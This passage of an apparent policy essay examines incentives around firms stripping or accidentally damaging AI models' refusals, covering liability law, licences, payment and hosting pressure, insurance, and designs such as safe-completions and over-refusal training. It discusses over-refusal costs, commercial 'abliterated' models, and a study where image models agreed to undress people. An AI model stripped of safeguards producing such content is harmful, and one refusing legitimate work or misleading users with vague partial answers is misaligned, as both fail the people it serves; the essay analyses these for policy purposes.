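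In the first example of the agency's finances, a less cautious chatbot left the agency $1,500 a year better off and outsiders $5,000 worse off. If the directive made the agency pay for 30% of that harm, the gain would disappear. The agency would then have a reason to test for side-effect damage and repair it, whatever the cause, but only if it expected successful claims fairly often.

The directive is less effective against deliberate removal of safety behaviour when customers use the model to commit crimes. If a company such as Abliteration advertises a model that writes attack software, and the model does so, a court might not consider it defective. Manufacturers have to allow for misuse only if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and breaking into somebody's computer is hard to describe that way. A business that lost its files in such an attack could not claim compensation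 under the directive, which compensates only individuals and doesn't cover data used for professional purposes.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts an altered model on Hugging Face is therefore normally exempt, while a firm that builds a paid service on it can be liable for its defects.

Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that the old rules still apply to products already on the market unless somebody substantially modifies them later. If the agency launched its chatbot in 2025 and retrains it next January, the retraining could bring the chatbot under the new directive.

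### Federal and state law in the United States

Federal testing of advanced models is voluntary and exempts open models, the ones outsiders can most easily alter. It therefore imposes no penalty on a firm that removes safeguards, damages them by accident or leaves them unrepaired.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The 10²⁶ total includes later fine-tuning, but a firm counts as a developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. The agency would have to repeat its fine-tuning job about 50 million times to reach that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect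 in January 2027, also targets large developers of the models trained with the most computing power.

Both states' laws thus put duties on the richest firms but hardly affect anyone who modifies a model cheaply. A large developer that fine-tunes its own frontier model remains covered, so the laws could lead it to check for damage caused by the fine-tuning.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made a firm responsible for its modified version of a covered model if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning. The computing threshold was 30% of the 10²⁶ operations that defined a covered model, close to the Commission's one third. If a firm fell below either threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the modified version from causing catastrophic harm. Developers would therefore have had to pay to guard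 against others removing safety behaviour, including sellers from which they earned nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would place more liability on firms that modify models. It would let people sue over defective AI systems, and would treat a firm that deploys a system as its developer if the firm substantially modified it. This resembles the European directive and could cover all three routes to weaker safeguards, if the victim could prove the harm.

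For now, victims mostly depend on state law, which often protects a manufacturer if someone else substantially altered its product after the sale. In some states, the protection is weaker if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. Courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her son's death. The judge distinguished defects in the app from the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case didn't establish who is liable when one firm alters another's model.

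### Licences that forbid removal

A developer can also use its model's licence to forbid the removal of safeguards. Meta's policy for Llama 4 prohibits intentionally removing the model's safety measures. Other developers use permissive licences that allow almost any change, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals. Lin and colleagues' study of web services showed that licence breaches are common. Enforcement would cost the developer money, while much of the benefit would go to others. A developer that gave its model away would also struggle to show how much it had lost, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's parameters at all. Unless somebody enforces these licences, they cost sellers almost nothing. They also cover only deliberate removal.

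European law gives developers reasons both for and against writing such a clause. Under the product-liability directive, a modification that the manufacturer authorises or consents to is within its control, and it can't escape liability by showing that the modification caused the defect. A victim might argue that a licence allowing every change amounts to consent. A developer would have a better answer to that argument if it had forbidden the removal of safeguards.

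Under the AI Act, however, the same ban on removing refusals could disqualify the developer from an exemption. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation or appoint a European representative, unless the model carries systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone alter the model without restrictions. The European Commission accepts proportionate, safety-related limits on uses that would pose a significant risk to the public, but whether it would also accept such limits on alteration is unclear. Meta is less likely to qualify anyway, because Llama 4's licence requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, and the Commission doesn't consider licences with such terms open-source.

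### The burden on small firms and open research

Many people object that Europe already regulates AI too heavily. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus mostly postponed this problem without fixing it. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, thinks the new product liability rules matter more than the AI Act for small firms that build their own software. Liability without fault is hard on such firms, since an agency could test its chatbot carefully and still have to pay for an injury.

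If the agency doesn't pay, the injured person bears the loss, even though the agency chose to modify the model, earned money from it and could have run a basic test of its refusals in an afternoon. The law lets smaller firms use simplified documents for high-risk systems. It also lets a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component agree not to recover compensation from that firm. These allowances reduce paperwork and some legal risk, but they don't help a two-person firm pay a large judgment.

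Researchers alter models to study what they could do without refusals, and a rule that made every modifier a provider could burden them as much as a commercial seller. Lowering the Commission's threshold far enough to cover a $1,200 removal of safety behaviour would also cover a great deal of harmless fine-tuning, because both use so little computing power. A better rule would make responsibility depend on whether a firm had increased the danger and was supplying the model commercially, as the directive largely does. Researchers who published altered models without a commercial purpose would remain exempt, as would hobbyists, who supply most altered models, so the rule would affect paid services much more than free downloads.

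Laufer and colleagues warn that a weak rule for downstream firms can lead developers to invest less in safety, but this applies mainly where developers share the revenue. Z.ai earns nothing from the altered GLM-5.3, so making the seller liable would do little to reduce Z.ai's incentive to invest in safety.

European politicians disagree about whether the EU needs new liability rules for AI. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. But the one-third test leaves modifications that use little compute out of the Act's rules for general-purpose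 models, and postponing the high-risk rules doesn't change that. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses how difficult it is to divide responsibility between the firms in the supply chain.

New rules would also have to reach sellers abroad. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the product-liability directive lets victims claim compensation from its importer or European representative as well. A company that sells access to an altered model over the internet may have neither. A victim in Vienna could win a case against a seller in California and then have to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment.

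## Pressure from hosting sites, payment companies and insurers

A firm that sells access to a modified model usually needs a hosting company, a payment company and perhaps an insurer. These companies neither make nor buy the model, but any of them can make the sale unprofitable by withdrawing. A court may be unable to act against a foreign seller, but the company that handles the seller's card payments can still stop serving it.

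Suppose a seller takes $500,000 a month, all by card, and keeps a margin of $100,000. The payment company earns 1% of the sales, or $5,000, so it is better off dropping the seller if it expects fines, disputes and damage to its reputation to cost it more than that. If 90% of customers then give up instead of finding another way to pay, the seller's margin falls to $10,000, which may not cover its staff. The payment company has this power because it loses so little by dropping the seller. Harm to outsiders affects its decision only if it bears some of the cost.

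This kind of pressure works best on services that charge users. Someone who has already downloaded a free model and runs it at home doesn't need a payment company or a hosting site.

### Civitai and its payment companies

The best-documented case involves image models. Civitai, founded in 2022, is a site for sharing models that make images and video. Many of its files are LoRAs, small add-ons that fine-tune an image model to produce a particular style or person. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* explains that users combine a LoRA of an actress with a model that already makes pornography to create sexual images of her without her consent. The LoRA itself doesn't remove any refusals.

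404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a Civitai feature that let users offer a reward, or bounty, for the best model of a person they named. Rewards were in a virtual currency that users could buy with real money. At least one bounty was for a private person with no significant public presence online. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found a large rise in downloadable deepfake models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face.

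Payment companies then put pressure on the site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai first banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people earning money from likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find. On 22 May 2025 it announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, however innocent. In its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai also partly blamed new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

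Civitai's card processor stopped taking payments the day after the ban because it was uncomfortable with explicit AI-generated content, LA Weekly reports. Civitai had introduced the ban to win over a replacement processor.

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Its users had already started organising an archive, and they copied many of the models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website let people search the copies by celebrity. 404 Media used the researchers' list and that website to trace over 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

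The pressure therefore worked on Civitai but moved part of the supply elsewhere. About a tenth of the deleted models are known to have reappeared on Hugging Face. The rest may have moved to other sites or people's own computers, or disappeared. The number of models is also a poor guide to how much people used them, since the archivists may have saved the popular ones first. Nobody seems to have measured how many such images people made before and after the ban.

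Tensor.Art, a competitor of Civitai, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Civitai later opened a separate site for content suitable for work, where customers can pay by credit card through Stripe, a large payment company. Access to card payments thus gives Civitai a commercial reason to maintain a safer product that excludes sexual content.

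Withdrawing payment services or hosting might work better against large language models than against LoRAs, which are small files that hobbyists can copy and use at home. GLM-5.3 is far too large to use at home, so most customers of an altered version have to pay a company to run it, and that company needs powerful computers and a way to collect money.

### Hugging Face's rules and the AI Forensics study

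Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content created "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. Before uploading a model, users must also take steps to minimise the risk that people will use it to make child sexual abuse material or terrorist propaganda. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) called consent a core value, but said the company would intervene in conflicts between users and model makers "only when necessary". The policy doesn't explicitly ban models that imitate real people. GitHub, a software-sharing site, has a broader rule against any project that is designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or that even suggests this use.

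Enforcement at Hugging Face has depended a good deal on journalists. In July 2025, the news outlet Transformer sent the company links to deepfake models. The company removed some of them but did not ban the users who had uploaded the most. Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the site still hosted many such tools, including some for making fake nude images of members of Congress.

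AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied the problem more systematically in *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), which examined Hugging Face's Spaces, small apps that let anyone run a model in a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture. The missing checks would matter little if the models themselves refused, so Bouchaud and Semenzin asked each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

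To find out what people asked for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, which another AI model classified. About 790 (73%) were sexual. Of these, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53 requests, involved a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people, so a ban on models of celebrities would not affect most of this demand.

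AI models did much of the study's classification, although Bouchaud and Semenzin checked a sample by hand. They could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. They did not record accounts, so they would have counted a user several times if that user got the error message and kept rewording the request. They regard 73% as a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but people who try an unknown new Space may differ from those who use the popular ones.

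The high share of sexual requests may partly reflect refusals elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that ChatGPT and Gemini refuse to undress people. Users who want to remove a woman's clothes from a photograph therefore have to look for another tool, while those who only want to remove the background can use either of them. Kireyev and Vitorino found the same pattern in Arena votes.

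Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image tools, and reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan repeated these replies and asked the company to explain the obstacles. A week later, AI Forensics used the web page for its study *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) to announce a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. A host could use a test like this to remove dangerous Spaces without reading every user's requests.

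*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal content online. On 16 June, before the study appeared, the European Parliament had approved a ban on systems that make such images. Stan reports the argument that a ban aimed at apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face. The ban's wording could cover a Space without safeguards, but it leaves room for dispute over whether the Space's author, the model's developer or the host is responsible, and the ban is too new for anyone to know how it will be applied.

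### Why a host might leave popular models up

Hugging Face does not charge for downloads, but it still benefits from popular models because they attract visitors, and it is easier to sell services to businesses when a site is already widely used. There is no public estimate of how much traffic the company would lose by removing altered models, or how much of its revenue depends on them.

Techzine's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at $150 million. The price is about 86 times that, which suggests that the company's position is worth far more than its current sales. Nvidia has a better-known name to protect, which might make it stricter. But it also sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it gains when more people use those models.

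Cost is probably not the main obstacle to basic checks. If an automatic test cost 10 cents per Space (an invented figure), testing all 1.5 million Spaces once would cost $150,000, a thousandth of a year's revenue. Repeating the tests whenever a Space changed and handling appeals would add to this.

For language models, the rules are harder to apply. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model with its refusals removed may not be designed for either purpose. In October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that another altered GLM-5.3 from the same maker was still available, as were other developers' models advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently. If a host judges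 models mainly by their labels, sellers can keep offering the same model by changing its description.

### Insurance exclusions

Insurers could influence many more firms than Hugging Face can, including those that damage safety behaviour by accident. For now, though, many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. The definition in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* applies to any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code, which would include the travel agency's chatbot.

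Another insurer, Berkley, offers an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt the standard exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told the journal that she expects rapid adoption. She also said that some insurers may cover AI for a higher premium, because businesses use AI so widely that a policy excluding it would be hard to sell. Older policies may cover AI because they don't mention it, and Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber and technology policies may still pay for some losses.

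An exclusion makes a firm bear more of its own losses, but that doesn't always give a small firm enough reason to repair its model. Suppose the agency's weakened chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100,000 claim, and spending $500 a year on testing and repair would cut that chance to 0.5%. The repair would prevent $1,500 a year in expected claims. If the agency has insurance at a fixed premium, the insurer gets all of that benefit. If its policy excludes AI and it has only $20,000 to lose, the repair saves it 1.5% of $20,000, or $300 a year, which is less than the repair costs, so it still won't pay for it. An insurer that tested the chatbot could offer to cut the premium by $1,000 for a repaired model, and both would gain.

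There is little evidence that insurers offer anything like this. The standard exclusions, as publicly described, depend on whether generative AI caused the harm and mention neither fine-tuning nor testing, so a careful bank would lose the same cover as a careless one. Some insurers may ask about testing when they negotiate individual policies, and some certificates may require it, but there is no good public evidence of how often either happens or whether a firm has to test again after fine-tuning.

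Insurers also seem to be reacting mostly to other kinds of claim. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, with patents, copyright and privacy among the main subjects. An insurer worried about copyright has little reason to check whether a chatbot still refuses dangerous requests.

### Lawful business that gets cut off

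Private companies can act faster than legislators, but no public rule governs what they block, and they often block lawful material. Civitai's ban covers harmless portraits as well as pornography. Two of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face were of Vladimir Putin, and people might well want those for satire.

Payment companies have made some odd choices. 404 Media reports that Stripe processed payments for Civitai despite Stripe's ban on adult content, then cut off WishTender, a gift site that allows no nudity but is friendly to sex workers. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, a site where performers sell images and videos, banned some drawings of animal characters because payment companies classed them as simulated bestiality.

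Hosts can also be inconsistent about which models they remove, including political ones. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed models of the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A security firm or moderation team that needs a model with fewer refusals has reason to worry that a host could remove it while keeping similar models.

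These mistakes follow from the payment company's calculation. If it earns $50 a month from a small lawful business and sees even a 1% chance of a $10,000 problem, it will drop the business, whatever the business is worth to its owner and customers. This resembles over-refusal, except that the customer can't rephrase the request. A few companies are also gaining control of more than one of the services sellers need. Stripe has agreed to buy OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*.

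The case for private pressure is strongest where the content is already illegal or plainly violates someone's consent, because little lawful work is at risk. It is weaker for language models without refusals, which have both honest and criminal customers. Published rules and a right of appeal would help. Hugging Face's policy already lets users challenge a decision by email or before a certified dispute body, according to ConductAtlas. But hearing an appeal costs money, and a payment company that earns $50 a month from a customer may prefer to turn that customer away.

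## Product designs that reduce the demand for removal

Payment companies and insurers put pressure on the firms that sell modified models. A developer can instead give buyers less reason to want a model without safeguards. For the travel agency, this would mean reducing b, the amount it gains from a less cautious chatbot. Other designs leave b unchanged but protect safety behaviour from accidental damage, or make the damage easier to find and repair.

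### Refusing less often and more helpfully

Arena's voters penalized refusals, but how much a refusal annoys people depends on what they get instead of an answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* compared five ways of replying to a doubtful request. In the experiment, 480 people in the United States each asked chatbots eight prepared questions that sounded harmless, such as how vaccines work or how to recover deleted messages from a phone. The researchers gave each participant a motive for every question, innocent for half of them and malicious for the rest.

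The chatbot then refused outright, refused with a reason, refused but pointed to a safer topic, gave a partial answer, or answered in full. A partial answer contained general information but nothing specific enough to act on. Participants rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7, and the table gives the averages.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration | Transparency |
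|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 4.28 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with a safer topic | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Outright refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

An outright refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while a partial answer lowered it by 1.41. The motive participants were given made almost no difference. Participants were role-playing, though, so someone who really wanted to read another person's messages might be harder to satisfy.

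The transparency ratings are less reassuring, because participants rated the partial answers slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, even though the partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. Many participants probably didn't notice the omission. A firm that copied this design exactly would keep its customers partly by misleading them, which weakens another kind of safety behaviour. The obvious remedy is to add a sentence to the partial answer saying what is missing, but the experiment didn't test this.

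The nine language models in the study seldom gave partial answers unless instructed to. The automated graders that developers use in training may be one reason, since the six that the researchers tested often ranked partial answers last. A developer that trains with such graders gets a model that refuses in ways its customers dislike, and it could correct this by changing what the graders reward.

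OpenAI has made a change of this kind. Its older method trained a model to comply or refuse based on whether the request was acceptable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer method that scores the reply instead. It penalises unsafe content in proportion to the severity of the potential harm, and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. A student who asks how an explosive works might learn the general chemistry without getting quantities or instructions.

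OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. Compared with o3, an earlier model, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was much more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI found the same pattern in controlled experiments. People and automated graders both preferred the new replies, so in this case the safer product was also easier to sell.

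Partial answers are risky for a firm that can't tell how much information is too much. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach that a school might prefer. The model still refuses the same requests, but it explains why and offers something constructive.

Explaining refusals seems to improve user satisfaction only when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a chatbot's replies to 18 general questions. Each group saw zero, two or four refusals, with or without a reason, and the other replies were half correct and half wrong. Among people who saw two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

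The chatbot in this experiment refused because the information it had was missing or conflicting. Pasch found that users mind such refusals less than ethical ones, so the exact figures may not apply to safety refusals. Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate. A firm that trained its model on these ratings would therefore teach it to guess instead of refusing.

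Refusals had no clear effect on participants' overall rating of the chatbot, except that those who strongly dislike uncertainty preferred the one that never refused. This is mildly encouraging for cautious firms. But the participants were paid to finish all 18 questions, whereas the users in Kireyev's logs could leave at any time.

### Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests

Politer refusals still fail a customer whose request was harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to make a model better at telling dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In their tests of similar models, the reasoning often just led up to a refusal without considering what the user might mean. When the reasoning became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

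Their solution was to score the reasoning and the answer separately. Let z be the reasoning, y the answer, and M a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 from an automated moderation tool. For a harmful request, the rewards are:

reasoning: min(M(z), 0.3)

answer: 1 − M(y)

Training therefore rewards the model for reasoning through the harmful interpretation and then giving a safe answer. Making the reasoning more harmful than the 0.3 limit earns no extra reward. For harmless requests, training rewards the whole reply for being helpful, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

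Kim and Kumar first applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole reply. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, and answers to harmless requests became less helpful. They then updated the model only on replies whose answers were not yet fully safe, but this made the reasoning less exploratory, the opposite of what they wanted. Training became stable when they applied each reward only to its own part of the reply.

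Each model's overall score was √((s² + c²) / 2), where s is the share of attacks it resisted and c is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests it didn't refuse. The new model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for the same model trained with a single reward for safe answers. An earlier safety-trained model more than four times its size scored 0.909.

This measure is rather lenient, since a model that refused everything would have an s of 1 and a c of 0 and still score 0.707. The improvement is modest, and Kim and Kumar showed it only for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A firm that adopted the method would have to hide or filter the model's reasoning, because the training deliberately puts harmful ideas in it.

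Anthropic has made larger reductions in blocked requests on a commercial model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after complaints about the model, the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the next version, in September, as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

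Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as before. A fall in blocked requests isn't enough to confirm this, because blocks fall whether a filter becomes more accurate or more lenient. The figures do show that a developer under commercial pressure can remove many refusals without selling a model that never refuses.

Improvements like these could change the travel agency's decision. Refusals cost it about $1,900 a year in lost commission, and it expected to lose $500 a year through refunds and lawsuits if it removed them. If customers leave in proportion to their dissatisfaction, replacing outright refusals with partial answers would cut the lost commission to about $780. If better training also halved the number of refusals, the loss would fall to about $390. That is less than the $500 the agency expected to lose by removing refusals, so removal would no longer pay.

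Better refusals weaken the motive for deliberate removal, but they don't protect against accidental damage, because later fine-tuning can erase a tactful refusal as easily as a blunt one. They also leave some buyers with nothing they can use. A security tester can't test a website with half an attack program, and general information about fear doesn't help someone who wants a frightening scene in a role-play.

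### Lighter safeguards for vetted customers

A developer can serve some of these buyers once it has verified who they are. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. OpenAI therefore offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services, in which models give more detailed answers on subjects with both good and bad uses. The models still refuse to help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. An institution must have a service agreement with OpenAI, which also considers the institution's biosafety, security and plans.

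OpenAI has a separate access scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that access went to selected business customers that do legitimate research, aim to improve human health and have strong security.

The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for its mainline models, place risk on the customer. Applicants must prove who they are and show that the research fits their institution's mission. They guarantee that their answers are true and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The form also includes questions about controls against misuse by staff, including a named person who oversees access. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. If somebody uses the access in breach of the terms and a third party claims compensation, the customer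 must cover OpenAI's costs, unless the customer is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

These terms move part of e, the harm to outsiders, into c, the loss the customer expects to bear. Thinking Machines also makes its customers pay for claims, but OpenAI vets customers first, and a university has more to lose than an anonymous account holder. The customer promises to pay only for breaches of the terms. If a researcher follows the terms and the work still helps someone cause harm, OpenAI bears the loss, or the victims do if nobody can trace the harm to the model.

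Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells the same underlying model under two names, and that Fable's stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology let the company offer Fable to everyone. Fable still passes blocked requests to an older model. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

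Anthropic widened its programme for security professionals in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides it into three levels of access, so that a team can apply for the one that suits its work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as offering models without their filters in return for closer monitoring. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) refers to fewer safeguards, which is closer to Anthropic's own account of reduced blocking.

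Whether lighter safeguards have become a paid feature depends partly on price. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Anthropic charges no premium per token for the less restricted version. OpenAI pays the access costs of some vetted biodefence teams, including academic, non-profit and small ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. A company that simply wanted to sell exemptions from its safety rules would be unlikely to do either.

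Being a large customer still helps. OpenAI's special access programme requires a service agreement, and customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme. They use it through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The product limits what customers can do with the model instead of checking who they are. It suits a bank that wants to secure its own software, but not a tester who attacks other firms' systems with their permission.

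Qualifying is also a greater burden for small firms. Suppose the application, security policies and access reviews take 50 hours at $80 an hour. That $4,000 is $8 per person at an institute with 500 researchers, but $2,000 per person at a two-person firm. The small security firm in Nairobi might still find it easier to use Abliteration, which lets anyone sign up.

The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it judges the applications and earns money from the customers it accepts. A careless approval that led to a disaster could cost the developer far more than one customer's fees, but only if somebody traced the disaster back to the approval. If the developer published how many applicants it rejects and why, outsiders could more easily tell whether its vetting is careful or just a sales formality.

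Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that the company built using feedback from government customers. The models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and Anthropic says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. Only agencies that work in classified environments can use them, according to The Washington Times (2025).

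A model that refuses to summarise a classified document for an analyst who has permission to read it is over-refusing, and training away that refusal need not make anyone less safe. But the agencies also use these models for intelligence analysis and threat assessment, where a mistake could harm people who never learn that a model was involved. Because the work is secret, outsiders can hardly check whether the models have also become less cautious in other ways.

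These programmes seem to decide who gets lighter safeguards more by institution than by price. They meet much of the legitimate demand from laboratories, security teams and government agencies, which weakens the argument that such customers need a model anyone can buy. A customer that gets a suitable model this way may also not need to fine-tune one, and so avoids damaging it by accident. But the programmes offer little to independent researchers, firms whose confidentiality rules forbid monitoring, or adults who want lawful erotic fiction. The last group matters commercially because erotic role-play was the most common product among the services that Lin and colleagues found.

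### Safety examples and tests

If the travel agency instead wants to keep the model's safety behaviour but risks damaging it by accident, the simplest precaution is to add safety examples to its training data. Some would pair dangerous requests with refusals, and others would pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much.

The most encouraging recent result for this approach comes from Guo and colleagues, who restored lost refusals with a small number of safety examples. If the agency added 150 examples of average length to its 5,000 conversations, its training bill would rise from about $49 to about $51. At 20 hours and $80 an hour, writing and checking the examples would cost $1,600, over 30 times the price of the training.

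A fine-tuning service could write one set of safety examples and add it to every customer's job by default. The same $1,600 spread over 10,000 jobs would cost 16 cents per job. A general set would cover requests about poisons and malware but probably not one from a father who wants to take his daughter abroad in secret, so the agency would still need a few examples about travel. It would also need examples of the warnings it wants to keep, because restoring refusals doesn't necessarily restore warnings or honesty.

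Safety examples in the fine-tuning data make accidental damage to safety behaviour easy to repair. They don't stop deliberate removal, since a firm that wants fewer refusals can leave them out. If the fine-tuning service included a set of examples by default, it could also annoy honest customers whose work resembles misuse, such as toxicology laboratories, unless they could change the set.

Someone still has to test whether the examples worked, and most services for open-weight models leave this to the customer. In the hypothetical estimate of a service's costs, wrongly blocking honest customers cost more than the test itself. Customers also face delays and end up with models they can't use.

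A hospital could use Li and colleagues' questions for medical models to rule out the least safe versions before any patient used one. Testing helps when firms neglect to repair safety damage, because a firm that knows about the damage has to decide what to do about it. It won't change the behaviour of a seller whose customers want a model that fails such tests.

Buyers can also make sellers pay for testing. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the researcher Saad Hossain argues that governments should assess models more rigorously before buying them for health care, education and other public services. If a health ministry accepted bids only from firms that had tested their models after fine-tuning, testing would help firms win business. Smaller sellers might struggle to afford the tests unless the ministry paid for them.

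### Filters outside the model

Fine-tuning doesn't affect filters outside the model. OpenAI's filters can hold back a reply to a suspicious user while they run further checks, and the user never sees the reply if it fails those checks. Customers can also give each of their users an anonymous code, which lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off the whole app.

The company that runs the filter pays for the computing, and legitimate users face delays and wrong decisions. OpenAI can't currently reverse a block on an individual code, so a student wrongly blocked from a biology app would stay blocked under that code. The app's owner might then lose a customer because of a decision it didn't make.

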